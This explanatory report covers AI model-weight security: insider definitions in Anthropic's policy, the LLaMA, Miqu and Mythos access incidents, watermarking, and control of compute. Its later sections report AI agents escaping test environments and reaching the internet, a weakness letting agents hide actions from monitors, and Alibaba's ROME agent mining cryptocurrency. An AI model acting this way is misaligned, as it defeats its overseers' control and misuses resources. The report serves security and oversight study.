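Habryka replied that such a reading would expand the excluded group to an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people, far more than the 50 to 100 that he and others he had asked expected. The lower range is close to RAND's suggested limits for SL3. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to weights, and thought that more of the people who met the definition would be inside Anthropic than outside it.

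The policy's wording gives each side some support. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the explanation of the amendment refers to the small number of "employees" who might steal a model. Hosting companies appear separately, under a heading for third-party environments. This suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. But the definition itself mentions only access, and it would be strange to ignore outsiders with the same access as an engineer. Habryka's narrower reading also leaves a gap, since a host's technician who steals for himself is neither an internal employee nor a corporate espionage team.

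### Three different head counts

The estimates differed so much partly because Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different people. Habryka, whose figure was larger, counted people who could reach the machines, in person or through an account. Karnofsky counted people Anthropic had authorised to access the weights. He later acknowledged that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to systems instead.

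A wider definition of "sophisticated insider" weakens the standard, because a company need not be able to stop anyone the definition covers. Suppose that 60 people at Tarn are allowed to request access to its weights, and that its host has 2,000 technicians who can enter the server rooms but have no permission to read the files. If access to the machines makes someone a sophisticated insider, the standard does not require Tarn to be able to stop any of these 2,060 people. If only authorised access to weights counts, the standard excludes just the 60, and Tarn must be able to stop the 2,000 technicians.

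Exclusive control depends most directly on how many people could leave with a usable copy of the weights, which neither number measures. If Tarn encrypted its disks and protected the processors' memory, perhaps none of the technicians could. Some of the 60 authorised employees might work only in an isolated room from which they could carry nothing out. Tarn's administrator has no permission to read the weights, but she can grant it to herself. To make this third count, Tarn would have to test its defences, because a list of permissions would not be enough.

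Karnofsky clarified that he counted a host's employees who had physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, among the attackers Anthropic had to be protected against. His impression was that Anthropic was protected against them, though he said that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka still thought it unlikely that Anthropic was protected. By then they largely agreed that most of a host's technicians were in scope, but disagreed about whether an attack by those technicians could succeed.

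Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that separates Amazon's cloud customers from one another and from Amazon. Amazon designed it without any account, even for maintenance, that would let staff read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware had often defeated such protections. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attack, which he took as a sign that data centres did not yet have those protections.

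There is good evidence that Nitro would stop a lone technician or a curious administrator. That evidence is less relevant to Habryka's scenario, in which a team has time, equipment and an executive who keeps others away. Both RAND and the SL5 draft identified physical attacks on processors as an unsolved weakness, so Habryka seems to have been right that a well-supported team could be dangerous. Whether such a team could work on the right machine for long enough without being discovered depends on arrangements that neither Anthropic nor its hosts have made public.

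### What became of the definition

Karnofsky said during the dispute that he would argue for a clearer policy. The next major version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), instead dropped most of the detail. It took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but it may change the particular measures.

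The footnote was gone by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions sophisticated insiders only in its history of earlier changes. None of the amendments listed after February concerns the definition, so the February rewrite probably removed it. In that rewrite, Anthropic explained that it had found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address.

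For the weapons danger that ASL-3 was designed to address, a developer should now make a strong argument that theft of weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This standard concerns the result of a theft and does not distinguish basic from sophisticated insiders. It also avoids the question on which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed. A company could meet it by showing that a host's technicians cannot take the weights, which would show that the company had exclusive control. It could also meet it without showing exclusive control, by arguing that the technicians are unlikely to give the weights to terrorists.

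Anthropic addresses insiders again at a much higher level of capability, when AI systems could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It recommends that even malicious employees "and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should then gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The necessary restrictions would apply to employees and contractors, including the chief executive. This goes well beyond the 2025 standard, which excluded the people with the most access. But it is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it on its own.

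The company's plan for that stage is to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whom it describes as "humans as well as AI systems". An agent with permission to work on a model's code, such as Tarn's coding agent, would therefore be an insider. The plan does not specify whether a cloud company's technicians would be insiders too.

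Another recommendation, relevant to Habryka's scenario, is that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google both develops frontier models and hosts Claude, so under such a regime Anthropic could reasonably stop preparing for theft by Google. Without such a regime, the recommendation gives no reason to exempt a host that is also a competitor.

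### Risk reports and the changes of August 2026

Much of the detail about current protections now belongs in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. It must record noteworthy departures from the protections a report describes, generally in the next report. This lets Anthropic adjust its security more freely than a fixed list would, but outsiders have to compare successive reports to find out whether an access rule has become weaker.

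The August 2026 report disclosed gaps in monitoring. According to rud.is' commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offline monitoring, which examines activity after it has happened, did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, so the plan to log everything was still incomplete. An employee on an unmonitored cluster might be acting within his permissions, but the company would have less evidence of what he did there.

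A second disclosure concerned outside workers who could only use Anthropic's models. Anthropic employs them, through feedback platforms, to judge the models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

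These workers did not need the weights to use a model without that safeguard. The figures are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the May 2025 amendment. Anthropic treated a few employees with access to weights as a minor risk because it thought the main danger was large numbers of people using unguarded models. From that month, it gave many people a model without one of its main safeguards. They were not anonymous members of the public, and Anthropic could cut off their access at any time, which it could not do with stolen weights. But a company that counted only people with read access to the weights would have missed all of these workers.

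On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced further changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests because an outside evaluator's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reduced standing access to systems containing weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and monitored more of its infrastructure.

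Reducing standing access leaves fewer accounts that an intruder or a rogue agent could use at any moment. It would not necessarily have reduced the number of sophisticated insiders under the 2025 definition, which counted anyone who could request temporary access as well as those with permanent access. The default block on outgoing traffic also helps, because it applies to programs whether or not they have permission to read the weights.

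### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's published measures, such as approval by several people and access that expires, resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI has also promised governments that it will oversee all personnel with access to its models. Because this promise applies to anyone with access, regardless of employer, it could include a host's staff, but it doesn't limit their number.

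The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out security levels to apply as models become more dangerous. At one level, anyone outside the core research team would need someone else's agreement to access the weights, with exceptions for business needs. At a stricter level, staff could access them only through hardened workstations that keep detailed logs. These measures were for future models and did not describe who had access at the time. The framework is unusual in having separate access rules for a research team, which suggests that the company expected members of that team to keep more freedom than other employees. Google largely runs its own data centres, so many of the technicians whose status Habryka and Karnofsky debated would be its own employees.

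None of these documents gives the number of employees, contractors or hosts' staff who can read the weights or reach the machines that hold them. They also omit how often a second person refuses a request, how many exceptions to the rules remain, and how much data can leave in an hour. There are reasons for some of this secrecy, since a thief could use the exact data limit to plan a slow theft, and a list of names would show whom to bribe. The total number of people with access would reveal much less, and would let outsiders compare a company with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20.

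Anthropic's policy sets no maximum number of people who can have access to model weights, but it does set a minimum number who must receive its Risk Reports. Since July 2026, the unredacted reports must go to at least 200 employees, which is meant to ensure that enough people can raise concerns about what the public version leaves out. Previously all staff with regular clearance received them, but as the company grew, it decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

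## Access given to partners and contractors in the LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos cases

Developers often give researchers, early customers and evaluation contractors access to a model before the public has it. The developer does not manage these outsiders' staff, passwords or computers. Models from Meta, Mistral and Anthropic have each reached people whom the developer had not approved. Meta and Mistral had given outsiders the weights, while the Anthropic case involved only access to use the model.

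### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced four LLaMA language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it offered access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. Successful applicants received a link to download the weights, so each obtained a complete copy.

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* granted a personal, revocable licence for non-commercial research only. Licensees could not transfer or sublicense it, but they could distribute the software for their own research if they enclosed a copy of the licence. The agreement did not require recipients to apply to Meta, so the approval process controlled who could download the files from Meta more than who could hold them. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice, but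 the agreement did not require former licensees to delete the weights.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent. Torrent users pass pieces of the files to each other as they download, so there is no central server to switch off. Meta did not deny the leak. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy. Sharing the files with everyone on 4chan is hard to describe as the poster's own research, so it probably ended their licence, but this had no effect on the copies.

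Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn, made them much easier to get. He started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found among its files the original link that Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and it delivered the models from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have 118 billion parameters between them. If each parameter took up two bytes, the whole set came to 236 gigabytes:

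236,000 megabytes ÷ 220 megabytes per second = about 1,073 seconds, or 18 minutes

Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. In that time, one person could have downloaded the full set six times. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put his own copy on a Cloudflare storage service. Most such services charge for outgoing data, which makes it expensive to give a large model to thousands of strangers, but this one did not. He then changed his download script to fetch the weights from the new address, as he recorded at the time in *llama-dl*.

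### What the takedown notices achieved

On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, llama-dl. Meta used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, counting the original and other users' copies.

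The llama-dl repository held a short script and a page of instructions, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers. Removing it and others like it made the weights harder to find but deleted no copies of them. The script survived too, because someone kept a copy of the repository on another site. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page that hosted LLaMA, and a staff member posting as osanseviero passed on the request in *Legal issue(s)*. Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

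DMCA takedown notices work on identifiable companies that want to obey the law, and even then the removal may be temporary. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can contest a removal, and GitHub then restores the material in 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. The procedure does not settle whether copyright covers model weights.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was "in the worst place of all". The model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. The notices probably made this worse, since careful universities would respect them while criminals would still use the torrent. They may still have had some commercial value, because a company that openly built a product on a leaked copy would have known that Meta was prepared to assert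 its rights.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering the model through an interface instead. Their letter, which the U.S. Senate (2023) published, argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Simple arithmetic supports them if the number of recipients was large. Suppose each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is:

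With 100 recipients: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = about 10 per cent

With 1,000 recipients: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 63 per cent

Meta said it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), but it later tightened its licence terms. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, a later Llama licence requires licensees to delete the model when the licence ends. This gives Meta a clearer claim against a known licensee who keeps a copy, but is not much use against an anonymous one.

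### Mistral's Miqu, January 2024

Mistral, a French developer, trained a model based on Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. At least one of them received a copy of the weights. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, later said the company had distributed the model "quite openly", but he did not say what the customers had agreed to.

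In January 2024 a model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, instead blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, according to VentureBeat. He described the file as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model.

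Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely so that the file takes up less space. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. The Decoder reported that the quantised Miqu model matched or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests by users, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. This supports RAND's advice to plan for thieves who shrink the file.

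Mistral could stop supplying this customer with new models and pursue whatever rights its contract gave it, but it presumably had no direct relationship with the employee before the leak. Because the customer chose which of its own staff could open the file, a list of everyone Mistral had approved would not have included everyone with read access.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model to recognise copies later. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, picks 20 of the model's weights and moves each one very slightly up or down in every copy it hands out. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns, so each customer can have a different one. If a copy turns up online, Tarn compares those 20 weights with its private list of customers' patterns. A random pattern would match a particular customer's about once in a million times.

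The mark has to survive changes to the file. If a quantised format stores numbers in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.513 and 0.515 both become 0.5, which erases the difference between two customers' copies. Tarn could make larger changes, spread each mark over many weights, or add the marks after quantising. It could also train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then test a suspect online service without seeing its files. Mensch did not say which method Mistral had used.

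Customers can also work together. If two of them compare their copies, they will find differences at about ten of the 20 weights and can scramble those. The other ten marks are the same in both files, so comparison doesn't reveal them. Tarn can then search its list for pairs of customers whose shared marks all appear in the leaked file. Unfortunately, many innocent pairs will pass this test. Two innocent customers share a mark at a given weight half the time, and the leaked file contradicts a shared mark half the time, so the chance of a contradiction is one in four. The chance of no contradiction at any of the 20 weights is:

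(3/4)²⁰ = about 0.003

A thousand customers make 499,500 pairs, so roughly 1,600 innocent pairs would fit the evidence as well as the guilty one. With 200 marked weights, the chance that any innocent pair would fit is negligible. Tarn can easily mark 200 of a model's billions of weights, though a larger group of customers could find more of the marks.

In the LLaMA case, the evidence of the leak's source seems to have been cruder. Presser believed that Meta had generated a separate download link for each approved person and could find the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its records. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the model, which may be the same link. A link is a weak safeguard because the leaker included it by accident and could have left it out. A pattern in the weights is harder to remove, because doing so requires knowing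 where it is or altering so many weights that the model may get worse.

Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy, not the person who leaked it. If the copy that Tarn sent to a hospital appears online, the leaker may be a hospital employee, an intruder who broke into the hospital's computers, or someone at Tarn who prepared the file. Tarn would need the hospital's access records to narrow this down. The threat of being traced may make recipients more careful, and the mark could be useful evidence in a legal claim against whoever copied the file. But a marked model runs as well as an unmarked one, and the mark doesn't let Tarn find or delete other copies.

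### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could improve their defences before a wider release. These companies and at least one contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models received access to use the model. The contract terms are not public, but Jungco (2026) notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that Anthropic did not intend the model for public use.

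On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. The group gathered information about unreleased models in a private channel on Discord, a chat service. One member worked for the contractor, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get in (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The account could reach Anthropic's most closely guarded model, whatever access Anthropic had meant the contractor's staff to have.

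Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model. Its evidence about how the group used the model is weaker, because the claim that members had not used it for cybersecurity purposes came from one unnamed person.

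David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the incident was "bound to happen" because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The LLaMA arithmetic makes his general point plausible. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, not through a partner company, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept it out.

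### Recalling access and recalling a copy

Anthropic controlled the servers running Mythos, so it could end the group's access by disabling the contractor's account, leaving the group with only the answers it had already received. Meta could also disable its LLaMA download link, and did so within two hours, but by then people had used the link to download the complete model.

People with a copy of a model can also improve it. Presser found that the code supplied with LLaMA gave poor results, so he changed a few settings, added a penalty for repetition, and got much better text within days. If Meta had discovered a dangerous flaw in LLaMA, it could have corrected the version on its own servers but not the copies in circulation. Anthropic could change Mythos Preview, add a filter or withdraw the model, and this would affect every user, authorised or not. It could also check its records, if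 it kept them, to see what the group had asked. Meta had no such way to learn what people did with LLaMA on their own computers.

If everyone at a contractor works through one account, Anthropic has to stop all of their evaluations to exclude one outsider. With separate accounts, it can block only the one the outsider is using and see whose credentials were used. Anthropic also has to notice the outsider before it can cut off access, and an outsider with a contractor's password can look much like the contractor. The Mythos group reportedly used the model regularly until Bloomberg published its story.

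A developer also cannot recall the answers a model has already given. Most are harmless, but a hacking model might write a working attack on a flaw in widely used software. The user would still have that attack after losing access to the model, and it would remain dangerous until the software's maker repaired the flaw and customers installed the update. A user with enough saved answers might also attempt distillation. The preview's restrictions were meant to give defenders time, so even a short period of unauthorised use could matter.

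### Confirmed leaks since Miqu

A simple news search found no later theft or leak of a frontier developer's weights that the developer has confirmed. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since copying can go unnoticed and a developer that notices has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Miqu became public only because the person who took it posted it online, whereas a competitor or government that stole weights would have strong reasons to hide them.

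In March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos, a faulty setting in its publishing system made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, including drafts of a blog post about the unreleased model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the system had made uploaded files public by default. The drafts revealed the model's name and Anthropic's plan to release it slowly to selected customers, but nobody could use them to run the model.

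## Control of compute at ByteDance, OpenAI and an Alibaba research team

Anthropic could expel outsiders from Mythos Preview because it controlled the servers that ran the model. Inside a company, however, different people often hold different powers over the computers. One person decides how much processor time each team gets, others start jobs that use it, and an engineer on duty may be able to stop those jobs. Anyone who can edit shared code may also be able to disrupt a colleague's jobs.

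At Tarn, the research director sets each team's share of the chips every quarter. A program called a scheduler queues jobs and assigns chips as they become free, according to those shares. The researcher who studies medical answers can start jobs within her team's share but cannot raise it. The night engineer has no share, but he can stop anyone's job if a machine overheats. The software developer has none of these powers, but he maintains code that every training job loads, so he could ruin all the jobs by changing one line.

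These powers can also substitute for one another. A director who cuts a team's share of compute to zero effectively stops its work, and a developer who makes a colleague's job crash stops it without permission to do so.

### The ByteDance intern

In November 2024 ByteDance sued a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with a model training project that June and July because he was unhappy with resource allocation. ByteDance dismissed him in August. It asked the court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. In an internal notice described by Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance accused him of wasting computing resources by writing and modifying code to attack his team's research training tasks.

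Some people on social media had already claimed much larger figures, saying that the intern had tampered with thousands of processors and caused more than $10 million in damage, eWeek reports. ByteDance rejected these claims in a statement to the BBC. It said that he had worked in advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab, and that the interference had affected one research project and none of its official projects.

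ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage in public and to emphasise it in court, so the size of its loss is unclear from either account. The damages it requested may not reflect the loss either, since Marketing-Interactive reports that it sued partly to discourage similar incidents, after concluding that the intern did not recognise his mistakes. These claims come from only one side of the lawsuit.

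If the allegations are true, the intern would have been hard to identify by screening. His first-author paper on image generation, from the same ByteDance department, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, within days of the news of the lawsuit (Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*). A productive researcher normally has good reasons to edit training code. Limits on outgoing data would not have helped, because this kind of interference does not require taking files out of the company.

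ByteDance complained of disrupted training and wasted resources. Tampering with a training run can also damage its checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a portable copy of the model and the means of recovering a long training run. A thief would take a checkpoint to obtain the model, but a saboteur can make it useless for recovery without moving any copy.

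Suppose Tarn saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and keeps only the latest ten. At step 40,000, someone changes the code so that every later update is slightly wrong. Tarn notices at step 46,000, when its oldest remaining checkpoint is from step 41,500. All ten contain the damage, so Tarn has to start again from the beginning. If each step takes ten seconds on 1,000 chips, and an hour on one chip costs $2, the wasted computing costs:

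46,000 steps × 10 seconds = 460,000 seconds, or about 128 hours

128 hours × 1,000 chips × $2 = about $256,000

If Tarn had archived the checkpoint from step 40,000, it would have lost only 6,000 steps, worth about $33,000. It would still need to find out when the tampering began, which is easier if it records every code change.

Tarn could also cryptographically sign each checkpoint when saving it. The signature would reveal any later change but not this sabotage, because the numbers would already be wrong when the software signed them. The Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards do not adequately cover checkpoint integrity, and that the industry lacks a common vocabulary for events such as the sabotage of a training run. It recommends that companies treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and plan how to respond to poisoned checkpoints.

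### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

The ByteDance dispute reportedly began with a complaint about resources. Researchers at OpenAI had a similar complaint, but their company had publicly promised them compute. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, co-led by its cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

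Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One of the six said the company had never established how to calculate the share, and described several possible ways to do so. The table applies them to an invented company that had secured 100,000 chips when it made the promise.

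| Reading of the promise | Chips in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 per cent at first, and the rest at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get twenty times as many chips in the first year as under the least generous. Under the last reading, nobody could show before the fourth year that the company had broken its promise. The base for the percentage was also fixed, so if the company's total compute doubled every year, 20,000 chips would fall from 20 per cent of the total in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

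OpenAI also promised the compute for work on a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted some work outside the Superalignment team. The sources' account is therefore good evidence that the team did not get a fifth of the compute, but OpenAI may still have been on schedule under some readings of the promise. After OpenAI disbanded the team, it was much harder to believe that a large final instalment was coming.

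Kahn describes how OpenAI ordinarily allocated compute, which explains why the promise had so little effect. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and a team that needed more in between could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, while Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. The team published one paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. It could start jobs within its budget but could not raise that budget.

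Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the dispute over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023, when Sutskever lost much of his influence. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. In either case, the team depended on a senior colleague's ability to persuade other executives.

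OpenAI could have reserved a fixed number of chips in the scheduler for the team to use without asking. Executives could still have told an administrator to change the reservation, so a stronger promise would also have required someone outside management, such as the board, to consent to any change. OpenAI could at least have published the team's processor hours each quarter, which would have let outsiders see a shortfall long before the four years were over.

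### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers in jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then considered each kind of work separately.

The pauses OpenAI announced on 18 August were therefore partial. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model with strong hacking abilities, had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritised safety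 and alignment research among the waiting jobs, so in this instance stopping other work gave safety researchers priority access to compute. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability.

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged when their own models were dangerous enough to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, or behaviour that its developers did not intend. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

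OpenAI halted work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Teams of AI agents then tried to escape the company's restricted environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access during frontier training, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

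OpenAI's second pause is over. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start around 20 September. NDTV dates the model's escape to 2 September. That is hard to reconcile with an 11-day pause unless OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping.

The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October. The day before, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported on an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the two organisations found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not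 verified the repairs, so the case for restarting rested largely on OpenAI's own tests.

### Who could stop the work

OpenAI announced the August pause as a company decision and did not name who ordered it. It was more specific about how staff should respond to individual alarms. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, automated monitors check all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

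This arrangement assigns the decision to stop much more clearly than the 2023 promise assigned compute. It also takes a lot of compute, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the model activity it checks. It still leaves time for harm, because the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and staff could meet both targets and take an hour to stop a job. At 1 gigabit per second, a program could send out 450 gigabytes in that hour, nearly half of a one-terabyte model, so an egress limit would still be necessary.

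The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack. Pausing a job does not necessarily leave the chips idle, since another job can use them, but a company racing to release its next model may care more about the delay than about idle chips.

Formal authority over these decisions may lie with someone other than the employees who make them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, reasonably argues that the company's nonprofit parent kept full control over safety and security when OpenAI restructured its business. Yet employees decided how to supervise the models before the Hugging Face attack and how quickly to resume work afterwards. A board with the right to stop a training run can do so only if someone tells it about the danger in time and staff carry out its order.

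### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A software agent may also start work that nobody requested. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this happening while the team trained an agent called ROME. ROME learned by carrying out tasks in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where it could run code and use tools. A scoring system rated its attempts, and the training software used the scores to adjust ROME's weights.

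Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. When the violations recurred across several training runs, they compared the alert times with logs of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic had occurred while the agent was running code, and the logs contained the commands it had issued.

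The agent had used processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control over access. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent's instructions did not include these actions, and its tasks did not require them. In response, the researchers created examples of safe behaviour for further training and, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), tightened the agent's restrictions.

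The matching times and recorded commands are fairly strong evidence that the actions came through the agent. The evidence about why it acted this way is much weaker. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions against treating it as a conscious choice. Live Science also suggests that mining helped the agent pursue a high score, but *Let It Flow* reports no experiment showing that episodes with mining scored higher. Its description of the incident omits how many processors were involved, how long they were mining, and who would have received the money.

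The case shows that an authorised job can include unauthorised activity. The team had approved the training run and assigned processors to it. Once the agent could run code on those processors, it could use some of their capacity for another purpose without going through the scheduler. A record of approved jobs would still have shown only a training run. The alert came from the firewall, although the team's system already had separate network restrictions for each sandbox.

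Software also controlled some of the legitimate allocation of compute. The team's training system moved processors between two stages, one in which the agent attempted tasks and another that updated its weights. It first assigned all the processors to the attempts, then moved some to the updates and back again. The researchers had set the rules, but no person approved each transfer. A company that wants to know who controls its compute from minute to minute needs to examine this software as well as the quarterly budget.

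### Whether an agent is an insider

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations should treat AI agents as insiders when the stakes are high. Their memorandum, which Apollo Research published in June, concerns US government agencies and contractors. They identify two elements of insider risk: authorised access, and actions that cause harm, whether or not the insider intends it. An agent can satisfy both, but most official definitions refer to people or personnel, so existing programmes may leave agents out.

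Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each agent in the circumstances where the agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and specifying in advance what behaviour would lead to its access being withdrawn. Much of the memorandum's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately put models in difficult situations. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models which lie or sabotage work in such experiments will not necessarily do so in ordinary use.

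Their argument also applies to an AI company, but calling an agent an "insider" can obscure important differences between agents and employees. An employer can check an employee's background and appeal to her loyalty, and a court can punish her, but none of this works on an agent. The company can, however, impose controls on an agent that few employees would accept: it can log every command the agent issues, give it permission for a single task, and withdraw that permission as soon as the task ends.

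Agents are also difficult to count. A thousand copies of Tarn's coding agent that share one account can reach the same files as a single copy, but they can do far more with those files in an hour. The copies may also share the same faults, so if one proposes a dangerous change and another approves it, the approval may add little protection. A second copy of the same model is less likely than a second person to notice a mistake or refuse to take part.

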